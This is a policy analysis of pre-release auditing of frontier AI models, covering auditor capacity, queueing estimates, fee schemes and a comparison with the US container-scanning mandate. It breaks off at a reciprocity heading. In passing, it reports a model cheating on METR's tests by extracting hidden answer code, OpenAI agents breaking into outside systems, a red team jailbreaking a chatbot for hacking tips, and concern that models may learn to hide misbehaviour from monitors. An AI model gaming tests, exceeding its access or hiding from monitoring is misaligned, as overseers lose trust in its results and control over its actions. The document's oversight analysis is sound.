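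Smaller companies also complain that the present system is opaque. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know which models are covered, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Without knowing the threshold, a start-up cannot tell whether to allow an extra month before its launch. Publishing the threshold would let start-ups plan, and the compute and size thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt most of them.

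A developer could also save time by letting the auditor work while its own staff finish testing. Under the August framework, reviews should preferably use nearly final versions, which limits how much the two can overlap.

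## Audit capacity and waiting time

A 30-day review of Heron would end 30 days after the developer submitted the model only if an auditor were free to start immediately. If the auditors were still working on a rival's model, Heron would join a queue. The length of that queue depends on how many models developers submit each year and on throughput, the number of audits the available auditors can finish in a year.

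### The existing evaluators

CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, which cites the Commerce Department. Its first agreements with developers date from 2024, so it has averaged roughly 20 assessments a year. CAISI also spends time on models already on the market. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) released with open weights in June.

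Accounts of CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Sexton also uses the larger figure and considers it too small for systematic assessment.

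The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a basic service and $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. The larger sum includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million.

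More money would not produce examiners immediately. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. CAISI has also had trouble keeping directors. The government hired and fired one within days in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later, according to the Associated Press.

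Britain has a much larger evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million), nearly nine times CAISI's appropriation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six because it includes the loan. By December 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 models in two years of work, according to its director Adam Beaumont in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025). In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

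This difference shows in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which, according to Transformer, list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. But even a well-staffed evaluator depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

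In the EU, the AI Office has legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack, but few people to use them. In August 2026 it had 71 staff in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. It expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Those posts would bring the two units to about 111 staff. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office also has to enforce rules, such as those on copyright, that have little to do with testing whether Heron can hack a hospital.

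Private evaluators tend to specialise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the outside testers that one developer used. SecureBio examined biological risks, Pattern Labs examined hacking, and Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour. If Heron needed all three, a delay at any one could hold up the release. Rival developers would also want the same specialists.

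These groups publish few evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025, three of them on Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement. It lists only two from 2026, as well as two broader risk assessment exercises. METR accepts no payment for this work, which protects its independence but leaves it without fee income to hire more evaluators.

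### Days of access

Evaluators have usually had little time with a model before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside groups given pre-release access by developers have rarely had it more than a few weeks before launch. The GPT-5 figure below comes from METR. The others come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen that draws largely on developers' documents.

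| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access began four weeks before |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | A week at most |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |

Five entries are too few to establish a trend, but testers complained of the same thing in July 2026. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some had only days with a model instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to it, with a limit on requests, and reached that limit before finishing a thorough evaluation.

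A few hours can be enough to find a serious flaw. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that a UK AISI team that simulates attacks got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. It takes much longer to become confident that a model has no such flaw, and a regulator that had to clear Heron for release would want that confidence.

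Extra time doesn't always help either. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

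METR did not consider either number a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. An audit can therefore finish on time and still require auditors to use their judgement to answer the main question.

### How often new models appear

Anthropic released the three Claude models in the table within 129 days, or about one every two months. In a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each matched Anthropic's pace, auditors would receive about 28 models a year. This is a rough guess, since developers release at different speeds and the law might not apply to every version. Models from open-weight developers abroad would add to the total.

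Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. If Heron would otherwise have led for seven weeks, it would lose 30 of those 49 days by waiting 30 days for a review that its rivals did not have to wait for.

If every developer waited 30 days, however, they would all release 30 days later, in the same order. Heron's developer would still postpone about $100 million in sales, but it would not lose its lead. The competitive harm comes mostly from unequal waits, so developers should worry about a queue even if the statute promises everyone the same review.

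### A simple queue

Suppose one team audits models one at a time, in order of arrival. Developers submit λ models a year at random times, and the team could finish μ audits a year if it always had work. Audit lengths vary at random, with many short audits and a few very long ones. The average time from submission to result, including the audit itself, is then:

average time in years = 1/(μ − λ)

The share of models that take longer than t years is:

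share = exp(−(μ − λ)t)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Both formulas require μ to be greater than λ, because otherwise the backlog keeps growing.

With 30 submissions and capacity for 36 audits, the average time is 1/6 of a year, or about 61 days. The inputs in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real agency.

| Audits possible a year | Average audit | Average time to a result | Over 30 days | Over 60 days |
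|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 days | 61 days | 61% | 37% |
| 48 | 8 days | 20 days | 23% | 5% |
| 66 | 6 days | 10 days | 5% | Under 1% |

In the first row, the team has enough capacity to audit every model and is idle a sixth of the time. Yet the average model spends about 51 of its 61 days waiting for its audit to start. The team cannot save up idle days, so when several models arrive close together or one audit takes longer than usual, the models behind them wait. Raising capacity by a third cuts the average total time by two-thirds.

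To finish 95% of reviews within 30 days, the team needs capacity for about 66 audits, more than twice the number of submissions. It would then be idle more than half the time. A legislature looking for savings might see the idle time as waste and cut the budget, and the long waits would return.

Long audits cause much of the delay. If every audit took exactly ten days, the average time in the first row would fall from 61 days to about 35. But the auditor would have to stop on the tenth day even if the model had just done something alarming.

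In practice several teams would work in parallel, and each audit would probably take longer. Suppose four teams can together finish 36 audits a year, with each audit taking about 41 days. If the next free team always takes the next model, the average time, including the wait, is about 81 days. If each team handles only its own group of developers, a model may wait for one team while another is idle, and the average rises to about 243 days. A common queue is much faster, but it requires teams that can do each other's work, and a biologist can't easily take over a hacking test.

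Developers also release models in groups. OpenAI, for example, introduced GPT-5.6 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. If all 30 submissions arrived in groups of three, the average time with a single team would double, to about 122 days with capacity for 36 audits a year and 41 days with capacity for 48. If a second country wanted the same auditors to repeat every audit, they would have 60 to do each year, more than either capacity allows.

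### Auditing fewer models in full

A regulator could screen every model quickly and reserve full audits for the riskier ones. Suppose half of the 30 models passed a screening that took almost no time. The team with capacity for 36 would then have 15 full audits to do, and these would take about 17 days on average. That is slightly faster than if the regulator hired enough people for 48 audits.

The screening has to pick the right models, though. One trigger the UK AI Security Institute describes is a model exceeding the previous best results on general benchmarks. That would catch most new flagship models but, like the present American threshold for hacking ability, it could miss a model whose main danger was biological. The regulator could add short tests for specific dangers, but they would slow the screening.

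Auditors could also review only what had changed since the last audit. After examining Sol in full, they might need just a few days each for Terra and Luna. But UK AISI warns that outside developments, such as better software for running AI agents, can bring out new abilities in a model that its developer has not changed. A review of only the developer's changes would miss these abilities, and it would depend on the developer describing its changes accurately.

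### Starting before the model is finished

Much of an audit could take place during development, leaving only a short check of the final version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving evaluators access to developers' live internal systems, which most third-party evaluations have so far lacked. Such access would also help with a problem METR encountered with Sol. METR worries that further training might teach models to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring, and says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out.

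Embedding four assessors at each of five laboratories, however, would cost about $7 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, or 70% of CAISI's annual appropriation. Embedded assessors would also be less flexible, because an assessor stationed at one company can't help when another submits three models at once. Years in the same office could make them reluctant to embarrass the people they work with, though rotating them between companies would help. They would still have to repeat some tests at the end, since late training can change a model's behaviour.

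### Automated tests

Software can give Heron thousands of hacking tasks overnight, and the same tests can be run on the next model. The Institute for Progress expects that tests could last for many years before they need major updates, so staff could move from writing tests to running them. That seems optimistic, because METR's highest estimate for Sol was already well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and tests that models have learned to cheat on also need replacing.

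Automated testing also still requires substantial human labour. Evaluators must try different setups to bring out a model's full abilities. According to the Institute for Progress, they may also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Heron might fail a task with $100 of computing but succeed with $10,000, which a serious attacker could afford. A regulator that automated everything to save money could therefore clear models that a better-funded test would have caught.

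### Private auditors

Licensing private auditors could expand capacity faster than government hiring, because firms can pay market salaries. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license and oversee the auditors, according to Transformer. CAISI would then need fewer people to test models but would have to hire people who could judge the auditors.

Khan points out that a private auditing industry would have to be built from scratch. She thinks the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five laboratories to examine. Her argument is strongest for the next few years. A single agency would find it much harder to keep up if the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations passes 200 by 2030, as the forecast cited by Mondaq suggests.

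Private auditors would also recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI and UK AISI. If a new firm hired ten of CAISI's examiners, the country would have no more skilled examiners than before. New capacity would come from training people or recruiting them from AI companies. Recruits from AI companies would know the models well but might own shares in a former employer.

The terms of the audit contract also matter. For METR's report on Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A licensing law would therefore need to include Anthropic's proposed right to publish.

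### Fees and the drug-review precedent

Developers could pay for the capacity. If the $84 million budget came entirely from fees on 30 models, each would be $2.8 million. Heron's developer would lose far more from a month's delay, even if customers later made most of the postponed purchases. A smaller company might struggle to pay, so the fee could rise with revenue.

Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses them to hire reviewers and in return commits to target dates for its decisions. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

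The evidence on safety is mixed. The GAO found that safety problems later led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a small difference based on few withdrawals. Frank and colleagues (2014), in *Era Of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings And Market Withdrawals*, followed drugs for up to 16 years and estimated that 26.7% of those approved after the law received a new warning of the most serious kind or left the market, compared with 21.2% before. Better detection of side effects might account for some of the increase.

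*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up shortly before the target dates. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be modest or very large, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Still, the pattern suggests that hurried decisions may do more harm than the fees.

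Faster approval also helped patients. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs that companies later withdrew led to the loss of at most about 56,000. On those figures, the law was clearly worthwhile. The comparison with AI is weaker here because drugs mostly harm the people who take them, whereas someone could use Heron to attack people who don't use it.

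An AI regulator could copy the fees without copying the exact deadlines. If it set target dates, it should check whether models approved just before those dates caused more problems later.

### Deadlines with deemed approval

A drug stays off the market when the FDA misses its target date, but under the deemed approval that OpenAI proposes, a model would go on sale if its review missed the deadline. Khan concludes that the pre-release check would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out.

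The queue can be used to estimate roughly how many models would go on sale without a completed audit if the team dropped each unfinished model on day 30 and moved on to the next. The share would be about 21% with capacity for 36 audits and about 10% with capacity for 48. These figures are lower than the 61% and 23% of models that took more than 30 days in the earlier table, because there the team finished every audit, however late, which delayed the start of others.

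Of 30 models a year, about six would escape in the first case and three in the second. Developers could instead seek a court order requiring a decision by a fixed date, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime. American courts can already order agencies to act after an unreasonable delay, but a lawsuit could easily take longer than the seven weeks a typical model spends at the top of Epoch's index. An AI law would therefore need a much faster procedure.

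## The US law on scanning every shipping container

The US Congress feared that terrorists might hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container, so in August 2007 it passed a law barring any container from entering the country unless someone had scanned it at a foreign port before loading it onto a ship. The rule was due to take effect in July 2012, but the government postponed it at least three times. AI companies and foreign governments could easily raise some of the objections the law met against mandatory audits, including that capacity is too limited and that other countries should get the same treatment in return.

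Officials thought such an attack unlikely, but GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009) cites studies that put the cost of one at a US port at between $58 billion and $1 trillion. When one missed container could do that much damage, checking only a sample looks reckless. Supporters of auditing every frontier model make a similar argument.

### What scanning involves

The law requires two kinds of machine. Trucks drive through a radiation monitor, which detects radioactive material. Some harmless goods, such as certain ceramic tiles, also set off the monitor, so when it goes off, an officer uses a handheld device to identify the material. An imaging machine uses X-rays or gamma rays to picture the contents, which may reveal shielding that hides radiation from the monitor.

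GAO reports that a container takes three to five minutes to pass through the system, and another five to ten if an officer needs the handheld device. Hong Kong shipped 894,080 containers to the United States in fiscal 2008. At four minutes each, they would need about 59,600 hours of scanning, which seven lanes running day and night could handle. Getting the containers to the lanes proved much harder.

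Someone also has to examine the scans. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could do this remotely, as its officers in Virginia did for scans from Port Qasim in Pakistan. But some trucks in Hong Kong drove through the scanners too fast to give a clear image, and one image from a pilot port left out a third of the container.

### The pilot ports

A 2006 law had already called for trials at three ports. Congress set the 2012 deadline two months before those trials began, so it had no results to consider. CBP ran the trials as the Secure Freight Initiative and added some larger ports. GAO reported these results.

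| Port | Containers shipped to the US, fiscal 2008 | Average share imaged | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% | November 2007 to May 2009 |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% | November 2007 to May 2009 |
| Southampton, UK | 20,687 | 56% | November 2007 to May 2009 |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% | February 2008 to April 2009 |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% | April to May 2009 |

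The first three ports together handled 2.4% of US-bound containers, and Hong Kong and Busan handled 16.6%. Scanning rates were low at these two big ports mostly because the ports agreed to so little scanning, rather than because the machines failed. Hong Kong allowed scanning at only one of its nine terminals, where drivers could decline it, and Busan allowed it at one of eight. Singapore pulled out before scanning started, and Oman postponed its trial at the port of Salalah.

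These ports had practical reasons for caution. Many of their containers arrive on one ship and leave on another, without passing through a gate where a truck could drive them past a scanner. Such containers made up about half of US-bound traffic in Hong Kong, 87% in Singapore and 99% in Salalah. CBP's acting head testified in 2009 that no proven technology could scan them.

Even Southampton had trouble with containers that came by train. The terminal operator had to put each one on a truck to reach the scanner, which cost about $60 per container. The scanning of rail containers ended when the operator stopped paying for this in April 2008. Rain also ruined a radiation scanner, which reduced scanning for two weeks.

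CBP concluded that scanning every container was possible where traffic was light, few containers changed ships, the host government cooperated and the United States paid most of the cost. Few large ports met those conditions. By 2012 CBP had cut the programme from six ports to one, as GAO later told Congress.

### Costs, and who would pay them

CBP roughly estimated that full coverage would need 2,100 scanning lanes at $9.7 million each, or about $20 billion in total. A more careful 2016 estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, put the cost at $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years for all 453 foreign ports that load US-bound ships, or $150 to $220 per container. Scanning only at the 121 busiest ports, and rerouting the remaining 3% of containers through them, would cost $12 billion to $22 billion. Continuing CBP's existing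 practice of imaging about 5% of containers would cost $1.3 billion.

The European Commission's *Secure trade and 100% scanning of containers* (2010) estimated that European ports would need €430 million of investment, about 2,200 extra staff and more than €200 million a year to run the system. Containers would spend two or three more days at the terminal, and direct transport costs would rise by about 10%. Ports that sent fewer than 50,000 containers a year to the United States might lose that business altogether. Southampton, where the pilot had scanned most containers, sent only about 21,000. The Commission strongly opposed the law, so its figures deserve some suspicion, but CBO had no such stake and also found high costs, in the tens of billions of dollars.

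The law did not specify who would pay or who would do the scanning. CBO had assumed in 2007 that foreign ports would cover the cost to keep their American trade. GAO found that the US government had instead paid most of it, about $100 million by mid-2009. Host governments lent staff, including 12 British customs officers and 18 in Hong Kong. Britain withdrew its officers after the agreed six months because the work was keeping them from domestic duties such as finding drugs.

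Four terminal companies offered to buy and run the scanners themselves and recover the money through fees. CBP officials disliked the idea because a company that profits from moving containers quickly has little reason to examine the scans carefully. An AI auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a similar conflict of interest.

The benefit was harder to estimate than the cost. CBO could not estimate how much scanning would reduce nuclear smuggling, because a smuggler could switch to a private yacht, an aircraft or a truck from Mexico.

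### Who acts on an alarm

Suppose a scan in Southampton shows a dense block where the paperwork lists furniture. CBP has no authority to open the container there, so it has to ask British customs to do so. If they decline, CBP can either forbid the carrier to load the container or inspect it on arrival in the United States.

CBP staff at Southampton told GAO that getting suspicious containers opened became harder after Britain withdrew its officers from the pilot. For about two months, the terminal operator at another port stopped telling CBP which containers were bound for the United States.

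A government that audited Heron from abroad would be in a similar position. Australia, for example, could block the model's sale there, but if its auditors found something alarming, they would need permission from the company or the American authorities to investigate further in California.

### Demands for scanning in return

Officials in Honduras and at the European Commission told GAO that they might require the United States to scan containers bound for their ports. The Commission did not think scanning would make anyone safer, but said that if its member states were scanning cargo for America's benefit, it would be difficult not to ask the United States to do the same. FreightWaves' *EU offers harsh indictment of box scan law* quotes a European objection that one-way scanning was "difficult to imagine", along with concerns about sovereignty and the transfer of sensitive information.

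CBP officials said that if other countries demanded scans of American exports, American ports would need space for more scanners and CBP would have to hire more people to read the images. Officials often could not tell where an outbound container was going, so a demand from only a few countries might force them to scan every outbound container. They also worried that the work would take staff away from incoming containers, which were the reason for the law.

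CBO calculated that reciprocal scanning could roughly double the total cost, to between $37 billion and $63 billion if the scheme covered every foreign port. The European Commission put the worldwide economic loss from the American rule at about €17 billion a year. It estimated that the loss would almost double if Europe copied the rule, and might reach €150 billion if every country did.

State Department officials told GAO that they struggled to discuss even agricultural exports or chemical registration without foreign governments bringing up container scanning. In 2008, members of the World Customs Organization passed a resolution against universal scanning, with the United States abstaining.

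This is evidence of threats and bad feeling, not of retaliation. The United States did not enforce the rule when it was due to take effect, so its partners never had to decide whether to carry out their threats.

Foreign governments had accepted a narrower kind of reciprocity, however. Under the Container Security Initiative, which began in 2002, CBP placed officers at 58 foreign ports to pick out risky containers, and host governments could place officers at American ports. Local customs staff did the inspections. Officials in Singapore and South Korea said the United States could have either that programme or universal scanning, but not both.

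### How the deadline kept moving

The law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security postpone the deadline by two years at a time for any port where at least two of six conditions hold. The conditions, listed in the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, include a lack of suitable scanners, too many false alarms, no room at the port for the equipment, and significant harm to trade.

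The department first considered granting extensions port by port. According to GAO, CBP officials thought each survey would take about two weeks, so a single team would have needed more than 23 years to visit all 611 ports that then shipped containers to the United States. Separate decisions could also have been unfair, because a port that got an extension could take business from a neighbour that had paid for scanners. By September 2009 the department had decided on a blanket extension.

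Before the first deadline, Janet Napolitano, then the secretary of homeland security, said that scanning every container was "probably not the best way to go", according to Security Magazine's *US No Longer Mandating 100 Percent Screening of Cargo Containers*. In May 2012 she postponed the deadline by two years, citing harm to trade and the lack of space at foreign ports, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, extended it again in 2014 and called full compliance "highly improbable", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*.

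In 2016 Johnson sounded more hopeful. The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution* reports that he committed the department to working towards universal scanning and asked for ideas for achieving it. He still moved the deadline again, to 2018.

### The mandate in 2026

Congress has not repealed the requirement, which was still in an official June 2025 copy of the U.S. Code. It is unclear whether the department has formally renewed the extension every two years since 2018, but there is no sign that universal scanning at foreign ports has begun. In 2018 Congress told the department to seek better scanning technology for American ports at least once every five years.

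The older, selective system has continued. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022) lists the Container Security Initiative among CBP's key programmes for sea cargo. In 2026 CBP was seeking to keep collecting the shipping data it uses to choose containers, according to PolicyRisk's *CBP Extends Cargo Manifest Data Collection for Another Term*.

A similar target for land borders has also been hard to meet. GAO told a House panel in January 2026 that Congress had required CBP in 2021 to plan for scanning every car and commercial vehicle at land crossings. Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026) reports that the share of passenger vehicles scanned rose from 2% in 2020 to 8% in 2024, and the share of commercial vehicles from 16% to 27%. CBP can do this scanning on American soil, so foreign opposition can't be the main cause of the slow progress.

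### How customs chooses what to inspect

Suppose a company ships a container of tiles from Busan to Los Angeles. At least 24 hours before loading, the shipping line sends CBP its cargo list, and the importer supplies ten pieces of information, including the shipper's address and the destination. The shipping line also reports the container's position on the ship and its movements. CBP's software applies weighted rules to the data and gives the shipment a risk score.

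If the score is high, American officers in Busan ask South Korean customs to scan the container and, if the scan looks suspicious, to open it. If the score is low, the container sails without an overseas scan and passes a radiation monitor on arrival in Los Angeles. The radiation check is cheaper than imaging, and CBO reports that CBP does it on every incoming container but takes images of only the roughly 5% of sea arrivals it classes as high-risk.

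Supplying the data also takes time. PolicyRisk cites CBP's estimate that 240,000 importers or their agents each make 34 security filings a year, at one hour per filing. That comes to about 8.2 million hours a year.

CBP saves some effort by learning about companies in advance. In its trusted-trader programme, C-TPAT, a company shows CBP its security plans and lets officers visit its facilities, and in return CBP is less likely to examine its containers. Universal scanning would remove much of this benefit. Three of the six members that GAO interviewed said companies would have less reason to join or stay, but CBP officials did not expect membership to suffer.

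Many countries run similar programmes, and customs authorities can agree to recognise each other's members. If Japanese customs has approved an exporter, CBP can treat that exporter's containers as lower-risk without repeating the whole assessment. By June 2009 the United States had such arrangements with Japan, Canada, New Zealand and Jordan, and the EU had them with Switzerland and Norway. The authorities recognise a company's security practices but don't vouch for the contents of a particular container, which CBP can still inspect.

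Supporters of the 2007 law could fairly point out that CBP has no real example to show whether its risk-scoring rules would catch a nuclear bomb. CBP can check the rules against ordinary smuggling, but GAO knew of no case in which anyone had used a container to carry a weapon of mass destruction. A careful attacker might also use a respectable company's container because customs trusts the company.

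### How far the comparison with AI holds

The 2007 law failed in large part because there were so many containers to scan, and frontier AI has no comparable volume. CBO's estimate for all foreign ports works out to $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion a year for about 12 million containers. The Institute for Progress estimates that a fully funded CAISI would cost $84 million a year, less than a twentieth of that. CAISI would have only dozens of frontier models to examine, from a handful of companies. The failure of container scanning is therefore weak evidence that AI audits must fail.

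Audits are harder to expand than scanning in one respect, though, because a regulator can't buy a machine that decides whether Heron is safe, and the specialists who can help decide are scarce. A port can add scanners, and the European Commission reported that someone learning to interpret the images needs about a year of experience.

One audit of Heron covers every identical copy, whereas 12 million containers need 12 million scans. But if the auditor misses a fault, every copy has it. Changes after inspection are also a problem, though a milder one for customs. The Commission pointed out that someone could tamper with a container after its scan, and it mentions electronic seals to protect cargo on the journey. But a developer can legitimately change Heron every month, so the regulator needs proof of which version the auditor saw.

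Selective inspection would work poorly for frontier models. Customs authorities can compare a shipment with millions of earlier ones, while a regulator has only a few dozen frontier models to learn from, and the newest may have abilities that none of the others had. The most easily obtained information about a model can also mislead. Selecting models by training compute would miss Wren, the small model that learned from Heron's answers. A trusted-developer scheme based on reputation might well have exempted OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. With about 30 models a year, it makes more sense to check them all than to guess which ones are dangerous. Risk scoring like CBP's would be more useful for minor updates and for the much larger number of small or modified models.

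Congress let the department extend the deadline wherever scanning was impractical, and the department used this to excuse every port in the world. The exceptions in the EU's Code of Practice and OpenAI's deemed approval could be overused in the same way. Handling 611 ports one by one was impractical, but there are few frontier models, so a regulator could grant each exception separately, publish its reasons and set a date for the missing audit.

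The pilots also suggest that an audit regime should be tested on difficult cases before it becomes compulsory. A trial with one cooperative American company and a month's notice would, like the scanning pilot at Port Qasim, reveal little about how the system would handle those cases. A better trial would include a foreign developer, an open-weight model and several submissions in the same week.

CBO found that imaging every container on arrival in the United States would cost an extra $4 billion to $8 billion over ten years, far less than doing it abroad, and could avoid the need for reciprocal arrangements. But a bomb could go off in the port before anyone scanned it. A government that tests foreign models only when they enter its market would also avoid sending inspectors abroad, but it would have no control over models still in training or open weights already downloaded.

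Reciprocity could be a bigger problem for AI than it was for containers. Reciprocal scanning would have been expensive for American ports, but reciprocal audits might require American AI companies to show foreign officials their most valuable secrets. CBO published its estimate of the cost of reciprocal scanning nine years after Congress passed the law. Legislators considering AI audits could ask for a similar estimate before they vote.

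## Reciprocal demands from other states

Legislators can't estimate the cost of reciprocal AI audits until they know what other governments would ask for. People use the word "reciprocity" for several different demands, and some would cost American developers far more than others.

Suppose Congress required American officials to inspect every frontier model sold in the United States, including those of the French company Mistral. France might then claim the same right and send its own officials to examine Heron. Australia, which has no frontier developer, might only want to see the results of the American inspection. Japan might pass an audit law that bound Japanese developers only while the United States enforced a similar one. China might retaliate by banning Heron without inspecting it.

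Sharing results would be the easiest demand to meet, because the audit has already taken place and officials can remove the most sensitive passages. A conditional duty like Japan's might even help American developers, since their Japanese rivals would face similar checks. Equal inspection rights would expose a company's secrets to foreign officials, and retaliation would reduce its sales. Governments can also combine these demands, for example by threatening a ban unless they get inspection rights.

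The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity in his 1986 article "Reciprocity in International Relations". Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value in a definite order, such as one French inspection of Heron for one American inspection of a Mistral model. Under diffuse reciprocity, a state follows the standards of a wider group and expects fair treatment over time, without keeping a strict account. Keohane warned that specific reciprocity can lead to feuds when partners insist on exact equivalence, and that diffuse reciprocity can leave a generous state open to exploitation.

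Equal value is especially hard to define for AI audits, because each government could sincerely call the arrangement it prefers reciprocal. If American companies submitted 25 models a year and French companies submitted one, equal rights to inspect each other's models would let France inspect 25 and the United States only one. Under a one-for-one exchange, France could inspect only one, because it would have nothing to offer for the other 24.

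### When conditional cooperation pays

Game theorists can work out when two states will keep an agreement that each could profit from breaking. Suppose two governments let each other's inspectors test frontier models every year. Either government could cheat by passing what its inspectors learn to its own companies, and the other would then end the agreement permanently.

T, the temptation, is what a government gains in a year when it cheats and its partner doesn't. R, the reward, is what each gains in a year when both keep the agreement. P, the punishment, is what each gets in a year without cooperation. T is larger than R, which is larger than P.

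The last symbol, δ (delta), is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last.

A government that always keeps the agreement gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A government that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when:

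δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.8 gets 15 from honesty and 9 from cheating, so it cooperates. One with a δ of 0.3 gets about 4.3 from honesty and 5.4 from cheating, so it cheats. A government that expects the next two years to decide which country leads in AI may be closer to the second case.

Giving inspectors more access makes cheating more tempting. If they could copy a rival's weights, T might be 9, and the threshold would rise to 0.75. If they saw only test results, T might be 4, and the threshold would fall to about 0.33. These payoffs are invented, but the direction of the effect is a good reason to limit what inspectors can take away.

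The most serious weakness of this game is its assumption that each government notices cheating at once. Suppose a foreign company releases a much better model six months after its government inspected Heron. Heron's developer could not easily tell whether an inspector had passed on its training methods or the foreign company had worked them out alone. If cheating has only a probability q of coming to light each year, the condition becomes:

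δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)]

With the original payoffs, a 25% chance of detection raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. A 10% chance raises it to about 0.91, which few governments in a technological race would meet.

Poor visibility also leads to false accusations. The American government might end a useful agreement because it wrongly believed foreign inspectors had leaked something. Suspending inspections for a year would be more forgiving, but it would also do less to deter cheating.

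The game also assumes two governments with equally valuable models, but most countries have no frontier model to withhold. They must bargain with something else, such as access to their markets or the skill of their evaluators. Companies hold the models, so a developer may also refuse a foreign request that its own government would have allowed.

### European requests for Claude Mythos

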